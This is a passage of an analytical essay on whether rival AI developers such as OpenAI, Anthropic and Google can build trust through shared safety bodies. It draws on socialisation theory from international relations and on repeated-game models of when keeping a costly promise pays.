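# Can rival AI developers build trust in shared safety bodies?

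## The question, the bodies and the meaning of trust

Several companies that compete to build the most capable AI systems also belong to shared bodies meant to make those systems safe. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google sell similar products to the same customers, hire from the same small pool of researchers and raise money in the same capital markets. Their staff also meet to warn each other about dangers in their models and to work on common testing standards.

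A company can sign a safety promise for many reasons, and it can easily keep the promise while doing so requires little sacrifice. Keeping it is harder when a rival is about to release a better product and the promise would require the company to wait. If delegates from the two companies have met every month for three years, is either company more likely to wait than if the delegates had never met?

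The term "shared safety body" covers any organisation or standing forum in which competing AI developers work together on safety. One such body already operates, three firms are planning another, and two agreements of 2026 bring many of the same companies together:

- Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its member firms agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.
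- On 29 September 2026 executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits, as described in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.
- On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris call for AI safety and security with executives of Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia, according to the list in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026).
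- Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, taking as their model FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, as Stan reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in all four. Microsoft helped found the Forum and signed in Paris, but did not sign at the White House. Google signed at the White House but not in Paris. So the firms meet repeatedly, but not always the same ones, which matters for any argument that assumes stable membership.

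### Trusting a person, trusting a firm

Two kinds of trust are easily confused here. Interpersonal trust is one delegate's willingness to rely on another, where a delegate is a person who represents a firm or a government in a shared body. Interorganisational trust is one firm's willingness to rely on another firm, whoever represents it. As a rough test, if the willingness to rely on a rival ends when the rival's delegate changes jobs, the trust was interpersonal.

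Trust between firms is a slightly odd notion, since a firm has no mind of its own. Zaheer and Harris (2006), in *Interorganizational Trust*, a survey of research on business alliances, use a common definition: the extent to which the members of one organisation hold a collective trust orientation toward another. They warn against treating this as one individual's trust in another. It consists of expectations shared by many employees, including some who have never met anyone from the other company.

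*Does Trust Matter?* (Zaheer, McEvily and Perrone, 1998) also supports the distinction between interpersonal and interorganisational trust. It studied 107 relationships between buyers and suppliers in electrical equipment manufacturing and found that the two kinds of trust were related but distinct, and that they played different roles in negotiation and in how well the exchange performed. A buyer and its supplier each gain when the other does well, which is much less true of two firms selling competing AI models. The study is a good reason to measure the two kinds of trust separately, but it doesn't show how much of either can grow between competitors.

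Trust in a rival's competence is different from trust in its intentions. One lab may trust another's engineers to detect whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, but doubt that its executives would hold the model back after a bad result. Joint technical work mostly builds trust in competence, because the participants see each other's methods. Relying on a rival's promise to delay a product requires trust in its intentions. Zaheer and Harris summarise a 1997 survey in which Nooteboom, Berger and Noorderhaven found indications that only trust in intentions reduced the risk that partners perceived, although the two kinds of trust were hard to separate.

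They may be even harder to separate in AI. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that measuring a system's safety may be extremely difficult even for people who understand its technical details. So when a dangerous model gets out, outsiders may struggle to tell an honest mistake from a decision to cut corners.

### Costly commitments, socialisation and selection

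A costly commitment is a promise that a firm keeps when breaking it would bring a commercial gain, so a promise to do what the firm would have done anyway does not count. Askell and colleagues list what a firm may give up, including the money and staff that go into testing, a lead over competitors, some of what a product can do, and the revenue from lucrative products it declines to build. They add that the lead may be worth less than people assume, since companies that enter a market late can learn from the first company's spending and mistakes. If being first brings little advantage, a firm's decision to wait is weak evidence of its commitment.

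The hopeful view of shared bodies relies on socialisation, the process by which members of a group come to follow its norms. In the weaker form, a delegate follows the norms out of habit, because that is how members behave, while in the stronger form she has come to believe they are right.

Selection is the rival explanation. Members may agree because those who already agreed were the ones who joined or were sent by their employers. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by the US outlet The Information, the three firms planning the standards authority, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had first sought a framework with the US government. That effort stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. The three firms therefore already wanted something like the authority. If its members hold stricter views on testing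 than Meta does in a few years, most of that gap might predate the first meeting. Selection also affects which individuals take part, since a company will rarely send someone to a safety forum who thinks safety work is a waste of time.

Older research on alliances does not settle whether contact builds trust. In the studies that Zaheer and Harris tabulate, Larson (1992) found that a history of interaction built trust between organisations, while Ganesan (1994) found no such effect from either the amount of past dealings or satisfaction with them. Gulati (1995) agreed with Larson, but he assumed that trust existed where firms had allied before, and treated the absence of shared ownership as a sign of it. His approach is a reasonable way to study how firms write contracts but a poor way to test whether repeated contact produces trust, because it assumes that it does.

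### Where trust can form, and where it can fail

Trust between two AI developers can form at three levels: between the delegates who attend the meetings, between the safety teams behind them, and between the leaders who decide what to release and when. Trust at one level does not automatically carry over to the next.

In an invented case, a safety researcher represents her lab in a working group on dangerous biological capabilities. After a year of meetings, she believes that her counterpart at a rival lab is sincere and that both labs should hold back any model that fails an agreed test. She says that hers will, and her safety team agrees with her. Then the rival announces a launch date, and her own lab's newest model narrowly fails the test. Her chief executive, who has never attended the group and has investors to satisfy, releases the model with some extra filters. The researcher had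 changed her mind, and her counterpart was right to think her sincere, but her lab's leadership did not keep the promise. The counterpart has now learned that her word does not bind her firm, which is likely to make the next year of meetings less useful.

Real disagreements between levels are harder to observe, but there are hints. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing development deliberately. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, so the divide is not simply between junior staff and management. According to an Axios article that Ya Libnan republished as *AI leaders beg* (2026), by late November many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their companies'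 most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

The leaders had by then reached their own agreement, at least in words. On one Saturday in September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development, as Berkowitz recounted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Eleven weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for binding rules, arguing that only law could ensure that everyone complied. In the article that Ya Libnan carried, Axios took the renewed appeals as an admission that the labs do not trust themselves or each other in an open race. That reading is plausible but not the only one. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. A firm might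 want such rules whether or not it trusted its rivals.

### Two games

Much of the theory and most of the laboratory work on this question start from one of two games. One is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AI companies have each promised to hold back their next model for six weeks of outside testing. If both wait, they stay level and release safer products. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other. If both release early, they stay level but with riskier products. Each company does better by releasing early whatever the other does, so both release early and end up worse off than if both had waited.

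In the strict version of this game, played once, trusting a rival's promise gives a company no reason to keep its own. Even if the first company were completely certain that the second would wait, it would still be tempted not to wait, because it would know it could take those customers without a contest.

Askell and colleagues use a looser definition, on which a company finds it in its interest to cheat *given what it expects the others to do*. Some firms in that position would gladly wait if they believed everyone else would, and cut corners only because they fear being left behind. Meetings that change expectations could help these firms a good deal, but would do little for a firm that intends to take the customers whether or not its rivals wait. The value of meetings therefore depends heavily on which kind of firm attends, and both kinds have an incentive to claim that they only fear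 being left behind.

This is also why trust is only one of five conditions that, on the same account, make cooperation more likely. The other four concern what the firms stand to gain and lose: large shared benefits if everyone cooperates, large shared losses if nobody does, a small loss for a firm that cooperates alone, and a small gain for a firm that cheats alone. Talking can correct a firm's mistaken beliefs about these stakes, but it cannot by itself reduce the gain from cheating. Repeated play with the same rival can reduce it, because a firm that cheats today may lose the rival's cooperation tomorrow.

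The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Suppose four players have ten coins each and decide privately how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four. Each coin put in returns two coins to the group but only half a coin to the player who gave it. If everyone puts in all ten coins, each player ends with twenty. If three do so and the fourth gives nothing, the three end with fifteen each and the fourth with twenty-five. If nobody gives, everyone is left with ten.

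Sharing safety information roughly fits this pattern. A lab that tells the other members of the Frontier Model Forum about a flaw in its own model uses staff time and exposes a weakness, while much of the benefit goes to its competitors. Each member wants the others to report generously. Punishing a member who holds back is also awkward in a group, because a lab that stops reporting in protest harms the generous members too.

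### What counts as evidence

A firm gives its rivals strong evidence that it will keep promises requiring sacrifice when it keeps one under competitive pressure, but only weak evidence when it attends meetings, co-writes papers or stays on friendly terms.

Attending a meeting requires very little commitment. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting in September but did not sign the accord, Hindustan Times noted. The Paris meeting drew leaders from Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone and the US treasury secretary, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but none of their governments was among the six that signed. Signing can also require little commitment. On 4 December 2026, executives from six technology companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, went to Buckingham Palace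 for the launch of a set of AI principles, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). One principle is that developers and deployers should share proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms, and it is hard to name a product decision that would clearly violate it.

Anthropic's conduct in November is more informative. Amodei announced that the company had put off the first stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, a delay he called "very substantial" when the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The announcement came eleven days after a stock market launch that raised more than $81 billion, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. So there was money at stake, and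 the delay is some evidence of what the company will give up for safety. It is much weaker evidence about shared bodies. The Business Times describes the company's own decision, which followed similar delays at OpenAI, and does not mention a promise to rivals. Crediting the delay to contact between the firms would require an earlier promise, a real temptation to break it, and some reason to think that the company would have given in without the contact.

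No single kind of evidence supplies all of that. Theory can identify the conditions under which it is in someone's interest to keep a promise, or under which argument changes minds, but it cannot show that AI companies meet them. Laboratory experiments can randomly assign people to groups, which removes selection, and can record exactly who cheated. But the stakes are usually small, and the players have no chief executive who can overrule them. Field experiments that assign real business owners to meet or not to meet resemble the AI case more closely, but an owner who shares a useful tip with a competitor gives up less than a lab that delays a product.

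Researchers can use surveys and interviews to ask delegates and their teams whether anyone's views changed. The answers depend on memory and candour, and a delegate may not know what her firm would do under pressure. Case histories from older industries include costly promises that firms kept for decades, but historians tend to write about the consortia that lasted, and these were often backed by a regulator or prompted by a recent disaster. Statistics on membership and cheating let researchers compare many firms at once, including those that quit. But joining is voluntary, so the comparison is still subject to selection bias, and some cheating goes undetected.

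The AI industry's own record involves the relevant firms and stakes, but it is short, and many of its most specific promises are very new. CNA reported that the accord's signatories agreed on 3 December 2026 to hire an external auditor by the end of that month and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can check whether the signatories have hired the auditor. Hiring one also requires a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a finished model while a competitor releases its own.

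## What socialisation theory predicts

Much of the theory about whether meetings change the people who attend them comes from international relations. Governments sign treaties that nobody can force them to obey, send officials to sit on committees for years, and often end up following the rules. Rationalists explain this by incentives, arguing that a government follows a rule when it benefits from doing so. Constructivists think that contact can also change what some officials want.

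The political scientist Jeffrey Checkel thinks that each school is right some of the time. *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* (Checkel 2005) considers three mechanisms by which an institution might socialise its participants: strategic calculation, role playing and normative suasion. All three can produce the same good behaviour for years. Their effects differ when that behaviour conflicts with a participant's interests, which is when an AI company's promise to its rivals starts to matter.

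### Three reasons to follow a norm

In this invented example, the members of a shared safety body expect each other to report any serious flaw in a model within a week. One lab's delegate has always made sure that her lab complied.

Under strategic calculation, she complies because rewards and penalties make it worthwhile. Other labs send her useful warnings, and she expects the warnings to stop if they catch her holding something back. The meetings may teach her better ways to pursue her goals, but they don't change those goals. Checkel wrote in *Why Comply?* (2001) that, on this account, people leave an institution as they entered it. She stops complying once the incentive disappears, so if a launch next week is worth more to her lab than a year of other labs' warnings, she keeps quiet about the flaw.

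Large rewards can still sustain behaviour for a long time. Schimmelfennig (2005), in *Strategic calculation and international socialization*, studied how countries in Central and Eastern Europe adopted liberal norms on democracy and human rights. He treats socialisation as reinforcement, which works when the benefits of complying outweigh the drawbacks over an extended period. He claims that countries that had at first violated the norms complied lastingly only if they had the prospect of joining the EU or NATO. No AI safety body can offer a comparable reward yet. A lab that left the Frontier Model Forum could keep selling its models to the same customers.

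Role playing means following the norm because members are expected to, without weighing each case. The delegate reports a flaw as routinely as she files her expenses. *Socialization and Organized Political Violence* (Checkel, 2013), a review of the field, describes this as learning a role well enough to act as others expect, whether or not one likes the role or agrees with it. Her behaviour is harder to predict when the incentive disappears. She may not notice a small change, since she has stopped weighing the consequences, but a call from her chief executive the night before a launch would probably make her start again. She may also lose the habit if she changes jobs, because it is tied to the role.

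In normative suasion, argument has changed what the delegate thinks is right. She now believes that a lab should warn others about dangerous flaws even when nobody would find out that it had kept quiet. The theory predicts that she will keep reporting after the incentive disappears and will also argue for reporting inside her own company, which a role player has no particular reason to do. In *Persuasion in International Institutions*, Checkel contends that compliance based on conviction lasts longer than compliance based on incentives, which is tenuous. He treats this as intuitively obvious and has not measured it. He also considers such persuasion fairly rare.

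Checkel distinguishes persuasion in this sense from simple learning, in which people use new information to adjust their strategy but not their aims. Simple learning could be enough for a lab that cuts corners only because it fears being left behind, since joint testing might convince its leaders that its rivals are waiting. If a lab would release early whatever its rivals did, either its leaders' aims have to change or something has to put the lab at a disadvantage for releasing early.

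### Approval, disapproval and the size of the group

Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard specialist on China's foreign relations, wrote in a chapter of *International Relations Theory and the Asia-Pacific* (edited by Ikenberry and Mastanduno, 2003) that most theorists recognise two ways in which joining an institution changes a state's behaviour. The institution can offer material rewards and punishments, or it can shift the balance of power among domestic groups. Johnston proposed socialisation as a third way and looked for it in the ASEAN Regional Forum, an Asia-Pacific security body with very few formal powers. Its explicit purpose was to develop habits of cooperation through consultation and consensus. This makes it a closer parallel to a voluntary club of AI companies than the European Union, which has courts and binding laws.

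Johnston's 2001 article, *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments*, focuses on two processes, persuasion and social influence. Persuasion is close to Checkel's normative suasion. Social influence means conforming to win a group's approval or avoid its disapproval, without a change of mind. A delegate may think the reporting norm excessive but still report, because she values the respect of researchers she admires and doesn't want them to think her dishonest. Johnston's later book on China's part in security institutions, *Social States*, adds a third process, mimicking, which means copying what other members do.

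Social influence doesn't fit neatly into Checkel's three mechanisms. It resembles strategic calculation in that the delegate conforms for a reward, but the reward is esteem. She would keep conforming if a commercial benefit were taken away, but would stop if the group could no longer see what she did or if she stopped caring what its members thought.

Johnston argued on this basis that a larger group may do better where social influence is at work, because approval and disapproval add up across the audience. A lab that breaks a promise in a body of thirty loses the good opinion of twenty-nine others, compared with three in a body of four. His argument challenges the usual view among theorists of collective action, who mostly favour small groups because members can more easily notice and punish a cheat.

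A large audience is harder to assemble in AI, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. A body can reach thirty members only by admitting companies that don't build such models, and a frontier lab may not care much about their opinion. Members also can't disapprove of a broken promise they don't know about, so a large membership adds little pressure if members can't see each other's test results.

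Persuasion seems to call for the opposite design. Checkel found that it worked best in private, with small and knowledgeable audiences, though he acknowledged that other scholars disagreed. In their work on human rights, Risse, Ropp and Sikkink argued that politicians who endorse rights in public become trapped by their own words and eventually come to believe them. Checkel doubts the last step, because nobody has explained how being trapped leads to being convinced. His doubt seems right, but public promises might be useful even if they don't change beliefs. A chief executive who has promised on television to delay a dangerous model would face some consequences for breaking his word, whatever he privately believes.

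### When argument should change minds

In *Why Comply?* Checkel proposed five conditions under which argument is more likely to change someone's mind. He drew them mainly from social psychology and called them preliminary:

- The listener is in a new and uncertain situation, because the issue is new or because of a crisis or a serious policy failure, and so has a reason to think hard about new information.
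- She has few ingrained beliefs that conflict with the message.
- The persuader is an authoritative member of a group to which she belongs or wants to belong.
- The persuader argues seriously and does not lecture or make demands.
- They talk in a private setting, with less politics and more insulation from outside pressure.

A rationalist could accept that newcomers in unfamiliar situations learn faster. Checkel's more distinctive claim is that uncertainty and an open mind are not enough, and that it also matters who is talking, how and where. He thinks the logically better argument often loses if a weak debater presents it or the listener has deeply held views against it.

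Checkel's main illustration comes from two committees that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, set up in the early 1990s. The committee on national minorities became politicised very early, partly because of the war in Bosnia, and its members spent five years trading concessions from fixed positions. The committee on nationality had a duller subject and attracted less attention. In one of its smaller working groups, people tried to change each other's minds, and at least two of them appeared to rethink their views fundamentally. Two people is a small sample, and Checkel says he has too few cases to tell which of the conditions matters most.

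In Checkel's theory, a crisis makes people more open to new ideas because it shows them that their old assumptions have failed. But the crisis in Bosnia hardened positions because it brought outside politics into the discussions. A serious accident with an AI model might lead delegates to reconsider their assumptions about testing, or it might harden their positions by bringing lawyers into the next meeting.

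Long contact predicts socialisation less reliably than one might expect. In laboratory studies, people identified with a group more as contact increased, but Checkel's review reports little confirmation of this contact hypothesis outside the laboratory. He writes that everyone agrees socialisation takes time, but nobody has established how much. Intense contact may substitute for long contact. Long contact may even have the wrong effect, because people who stay in a setting for years may simply learn "to just talk the talk", which protects them from the group's arguments, as Checkel (2001) warned in *Taking Deliberation Seriously*. When an experienced delegate speaks fluently about shared responsibility, it is therefore hard to tell whether the delegate has been persuaded or is just experienced.

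The need for time is a reason to keep membership stable, though none of the five conditions mentions this. A delegate who leaves after six months has had little chance to learn a role, and her replacement has to start over. Stable membership also carries a risk, as Checkel notes that small groups in intense discussion are prone to groupthink, in which members ignore certain arguments or options. Safety researchers in a close group could persuade each other that an inadequate test is good enough.

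Researchers on the EU add that delegates arrive with existing loyalties, which can stop their views from changing at all. *Social Mechanisms and the Quality of Cooperation* (Checkel, 2004) supports this, finding little evidence of officials "going native" in EU institutions.

### Predictions for competing AI firms

None of these researchers was writing about AI companies. The predictions below apply their conditions to a safety body shared by competing labs, and the last column is a judgement based on how such companies generally work.

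| Condition, and who proposed it | Mechanism it should help | Prediction for a body of AI firms | Do the firms' delegates meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of complying exceed the costs over years (Schimmelfennig) | Strategic calculation | Firms comply while membership brings them something they want, and stop when a launch is worth more | Partly. Shared warnings are useful, but membership is not yet a condition of doing business |
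| Frequent, long contact (laboratory psychologists; Checkel is doubtful, but thinks intensity may help) | Role playing | Long-serving delegates follow procedures without weighing each case | Partly. Bodies can meet often, but delegates change employer |
| Stable membership (an inference from the need for time) | Role playing, normative suasion | Habits weaken each time firms or delegates are replaced | Partly. The main bodies and agreements have different members |
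| Large group that can see what members do (Johnston) | Social influence | Conduct improves as more respected peers can observe it | Mostly no. There are few peers, and much of the conduct is secret |
| Small group (Checkel) | Normative suasion | Views change in working groups, rarely in full meetings | Yes, in technical working groups |
| New and uncertain issue (Checkel) | Normative suasion | Argument works better on unfamiliar dangers than on old disputes | Yes |
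| Few fixed views (Checkel; Johnston agrees) | Normative suasion | Newcomers to safety policy change their minds most | Mostly no. Firms tend to send specialists |
| Persuader with standing in the listener's own group (Checkel) | Normative suasion | A respected researcher persuades more delegates than an official or a rival's lawyer does | Yes, among researchers |
| Serious argument instead of demands (Checkel) | Normative suasion | Joint study of test results changes more minds than negotiation over wording | Yes on technical questions, less so on release dates |
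| Privacy and insulation from politics (Checkel) | Normative suasion | Positions harden once a launch, a lawsuit or a hearing is at stake | Partly. Meetings are private, but delegates answer to executives |
| Weak prior loyalties (researchers on the EU, as Checkel reports) | Role playing, normative suasion | Delegates with the strongest ties to their employer change least | Mostly no. Many hold shares in the company they represent |

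Technical working groups meet most of the conditions for persuasion. Their members face new problems, respect each other's expertise and can talk in private. So the theory gives some reason to expect that delegates will come to agree on how to test a model for a given danger, and that some of them will sincerely change their minds.

The prospects are worse for a decision to hold a model back. It affects the launch date, so the chief executive and investors get involved, and delegates are no longer insulated from commercial pressure. A delegate who holds shares in her company also stands to lose money if it delays a profitable product. A diplomat may have strong loyalties to her government, but she doesn't usually have a comparable financial stake in its decisions.

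Movement between employers can both hinder and help socialisation. It interrupts the contact that role playing requires, and it may make a delegate careful about offending a company that could hire her next year. But a researcher who has become convinced that labs should report flaws takes that conviction to her next job. If enough people move, the norm could spread through the profession even if no company has adopted it. The shared body would then have succeeded in spreading the norm, but the firms' promises to each other might be no more reliable than before.

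### Three objections

One objection is that researchers built this theory for states and diplomats. Checkel concedes much of it. In his review, he says that constructivists neglected power and took too many of their cases from Western Europe, where institutions are strong and widely accepted. Elsewhere he asks whether persuasion ever produces an outcome that powerful states dislike. The same question applies to AI, because smaller labs that accept a testing standard the largest labs already meet may have been persuaded by good arguments or may just be going along with the largest labs.

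His reply is that research on socialisation was never only about diplomats. Sociologists first studied it in families, schools and armies, and Checkel (2017), in *Socialization and violence*, applied it to national militaries, urban gangs and civil wars. This shows that the theory applies to very different groups, but it is only partly reassuring for AI safety bodies. An army controls a recruit's whole day and can punish him severely, while a delegate from an AI company spends a few hours a month with her counterparts and then returns to colleagues whose job is to beat their companies. The Asia-Pacific forum that Johnston studied is a better precedent, since its members were also rivals and it had little power over them.

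Selection is a more serious problem, because it can produce the same pattern as socialisation. Checkel's review describes how studies of military life credited the armed forces with instilling values that recruits already held when they enlisted. He adds that recent work on European institutions still often fails to rule this out. Selection could even mimic the effects of the conditions in the table. If researchers with flexible views volunteer for small technical groups, while people with fixed positions attend the full meetings, small groups will seem to make people more flexible even if they have no effect.

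Checkel addresses this by studying the process as well as the result. For *Why Comply?* he interviewed 85 people involved in debates over citizenship policy in Germany and Ukraine, and interviewed the same person twice where he could. Repeated interviews can show that a delegate's view changed after she joined, which a single survey cannot, but they don't prove that the meetings changed it. AI models have become much more capable in a few years, and a researcher who never attended a forum might have grown more worried over the same period. A fair test therefore needs to compare delegates with similar people who didn't join.

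For costly commitments, the most relevant objection is that delegates who are persuaded may not sway their employers. Checkel acknowledges that he focuses on individuals at the expense of the larger forces around them. But his two case studies suggest when a persuaded individual might matter. In Germany, which has many competing institutions and long-settled ideas of citizenship, he found mostly pressure and calculation. Persuasion worked better in Ukraine, a new state with centralised institutions and inexperienced officials. There, the head of the citizenship department in the presidential administration was a former legal researcher who was new to the subject and close to the decision.

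In an AI lab, as in Ukraine, only a few people make the big decisions, such as whether to release a model. The lab's delegate is seldom one of them, and the people who do decide have usually thought about AI for years and answer to investors. Changing one chief executive's mind would therefore probably do more than changing the minds of ten delegates, but the chief executive is also the person least likely to meet the conditions for persuasion.

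Some theorists don't think institutions need to convert anyone. *International institutions mobilize* (2013), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, summarises a rival account in which joining an institution gives people who already favoured its rules a reason to organise at home. Exporters, for example, may start to campaign for free trade once their country has joined a trade body. Membership of a safety forum could similarly strengthen a lab's safety team by giving the team a promise to cite when it argues against a launch.

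According to that account, however, the effect is largest where supporters were not organised before. The 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies who signed July's statement on slowing development had evidently organised already. Joining another body might therefore have less effect at their companies than at one where nobody has yet raised the subject.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

The most informative case to observe would be a lab that could profit from breaking a promise without the other members finding out. Suppose the delegate whose lab has promised to report serious flaws learns that her team has found one a week before a major launch. If she has complied so far out of calculation, she now keeps quiet. If she has complied for the approval of her peers, she probably keeps quiet too, because they will never know. If she has been playing a role, she may report the flaw out of routine,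 unless the stakes make her stop and think. If argument has convinced her, she reports it and argues with her managers if they object.

Researchers could separate the cases further by varying one thing at a time. Removing the commercial reward while the other members keep watching would help distinguish calculation from social influence. Checking whether a delegate still defends the norm after moving to a job in which nobody expects her to would help distinguish role playing from conviction. Testing for selection requires comparing how her views changed after she joined with how the views of similar colleagues whom the company did not send changed over the same period. That comparison would be fairly clean if the company chose its delegates by lot from a list of qualified staff, though few companies would probably agree to do so.

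Interviews can help when researchers cannot arrange such a test. Checkel asked people to describe their meetings as coercion, bargaining, imitation or persuasion, to rank the four, and to say whether the ranking had changed over time. He then compared their answers with documents and with what they said elsewhere. He argues that someone who only pretends to have changed her mind should give different reasons in different settings, while someone copying others should have few reasons to give. An AI delegate who praises a testing norm at a conference and calls it a nuisance in internal emails would fail this check, but researchers would rarely see the emails.

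Clever or manipulative behaviour is poor evidence that someone has not been persuaded. Johnston (2005), in *Conclusions and Extensions*, suggests that deeply socialised people may act more strategically because they are true believers. A delegate who sincerely wants every lab to delay a dangerous model might bargain hard, form alliances against a reluctant member, or overstate her own company's willingness to wait. To outsiders she could look like any other negotiator seeking an advantage. They can tell the difference by seeing what she does when delay would hurt her own company more than its rivals.

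## When repeated dealings make cooperation pay

A lab could keep its promises for years because it has an incentive to, without anyone there changing their mind about what is right. In socialisation theory, this is called strategic calculation, and Checkel expects such cooperation to end once the incentive disappears. When the incentive is a rival's future cooperation, game theorists have worked out how large it needs to be.

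### The condition for keeping a promise

Take the earlier example of two AI companies that promised each other six weeks of outside testing, but suppose that they now face the choice again with every new model. Theorists label a company's four possible payoffs in each round as follows:

- T, the temptation: it breaks the promise alone.
- R, the reward: both companies keep the promise.
- P, the punishment: both break it.
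- S, the sucker's payoff: it keeps the promise alone.

In a prisoner's dilemma, T is the largest payoff, followed by R, P and S. Let T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

Suppose each company keeps its promise until the other breaks its own, and then never cooperates again. Theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Whether it works depends on the continuation factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a company gives to the next round compared with the present one. At a factor of 0.9, a payoff in the next round counts for 90% of the same payoff now, and a payoff in the round after that counts for 81%.

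Write δ for this factor. A company that always keeps its promise gets R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A company that breaks its promise gets T once and P in every later round, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise pays if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating. The denominator is how far the cheat's payoff falls in the next round, once the rival stops cooperating. With the payoffs above, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At a factor of 0.9, keeping the promise is worth 30 and breaking it is worth 14.

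The relationship might also end because a company is sold, leaves the shared body, or falls so far behind that nobody needs its cooperation. If the chance of this after each round is q, the next round's weight is only 0.9 × (1 − q). Companies still have reason to cooperate if this weight is at least 0.5, which allows q to be as high as about 44%.

This is reassuring only if the temptation to break away is modest. If breaking away could win the market, T might be 15, and S might be −10 for the company left behind. The threshold rises to 12/14, or about 0.86, and the tolerable chance of an ending falls to about 5% per round. A relationship with a 5% chance of ending each round lasts twenty rounds on average, or about ten years at two major models a year. The companies would have to expect to keep dealing with each other for that long, which is a lot in this industry.

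The companies must also not know which round is the last. If they did, both would cheat in that round because they would have no future cooperation to protect. Knowing this, they would have nothing to protect in the round before it either, so they would cheat then too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round. The race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) avoids a known ending by running for at least five rounds and then stopping with a probability of 0.2 after each one. Real labs may face a known ending if they come to believe that one particular model will settle the race, because that model's release would be the last round.

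The length of a round matters too. A company that gives next quarter's payoff a weight of 0.9 gives one a year away a weight of only about 0.66. With T = 15, it would keep a promise that came up every quarter but break the same promise if it came up once a year. Frequent dealings therefore support cooperation, but holding more meetings helps only if the members exchange something at each one that they would be sorry to lose. Otherwise, twelve meetings a year about one annual release decision still make only one round.

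### How much trust is needed

Askell and colleagues define trust as the probability one company assigns to another cooperating. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a company does better by refusing to cooperate, however high that probability is. They note that repetition can make the game more like a stag hunt, in which each player does best by making the same choice as the other.

In the worked example, the table gives a company's total payoff over the relationship at a factor of 0.9. A cooperative rival is one that follows the grim trigger.

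| Stakes | The company's choice | Rival is cooperative | Rival always breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest (T = 5, S = 0) | Keep the promise until the rival breaks it | 30 | 9 |
| Modest (T = 5, S = 0) | Always break it | 14 | 10 |
| High (T = 15, S = −10) | Keep the promise until the rival breaks it | 30 | −1 |
| High (T = 15, S = −10) | Always break it | 24 | 10 |

At modest stakes, a company should start by keeping its promise if it thinks there is at least a 6% chance that its rival is cooperative. At high stakes, that minimum rises to about 65%. The payoff S is what a company gets when it keeps its promise and its rival does not. S does not appear in the threshold for δ, but it strongly affects these percentages.

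Askell and colleagues argue that trust and distrust both reinforce themselves. If one lab visibly trusts another more, the other can expect better treatment and has reason to trust it in return. A visible loss of trust has the opposite effect. They therefore recommend some forgiveness, so that one error or misunderstanding doesn't start a long decline in trust. They also recommend that labs open up in small steps, so that a rival has less to gain from cheating at any one step.

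The argument about small steps seems right for information, which firms can divide up. A lab can share one test result this month and a more sensitive one next month. A decision about whether to release a finished model is harder to divide. The account of cycles is also reasoned from the paper's model, and the paper includes no measurements of trust between AI companies.

They acknowledge that very rapid progress could make responsible development more like a game played once. Their analysis also implies that close competition makes cooperation harder, because a lab can gain more by cheating when its rivals are just behind it.

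### When a breach stays hidden

So far the rival has noticed a breach before the next round. Suppose that it takes k rounds instead. The cheat then collects T for k rounds before its payoff drops to P, and keeping the promise pays only if

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5 and a factor of 0.9, the longest tolerable delay is six rounds, because 0.9 to the sixth power is about 0.53 and to the seventh about 0.48. With T = 15, it is one round, so the rival has to find out before it makes its own next decision.

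Some breaches are visible at once, such as when a lab promises to wait six weeks before releasing a model and releases it after three. But if the lab waits the full six weeks and gives outside testers a weaker version of the model, its rivals may not find out for a year. A shared body could therefore help, without changing anyone's values, by shortening the time it takes to detect a breach. Engineers who compare test methods every month are more likely to notice that a rival's results look wrong. They can do this only if the labs show each other enough of their work, and a lab that intends to cheat will try to show less.

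### Larger groups

With more than two members, the public goods game is a better model. Each member holds one unit and either contributes it or keeps it. Let n be the number of members and a the return to each member from one unit contributed. If everyone contributes, each gets an. A member that holds back while the others contribute gets 1 + a(n − 1), and if everybody holds back, each is left with 1. Putting these payoffs into the earlier condition gives the threshold

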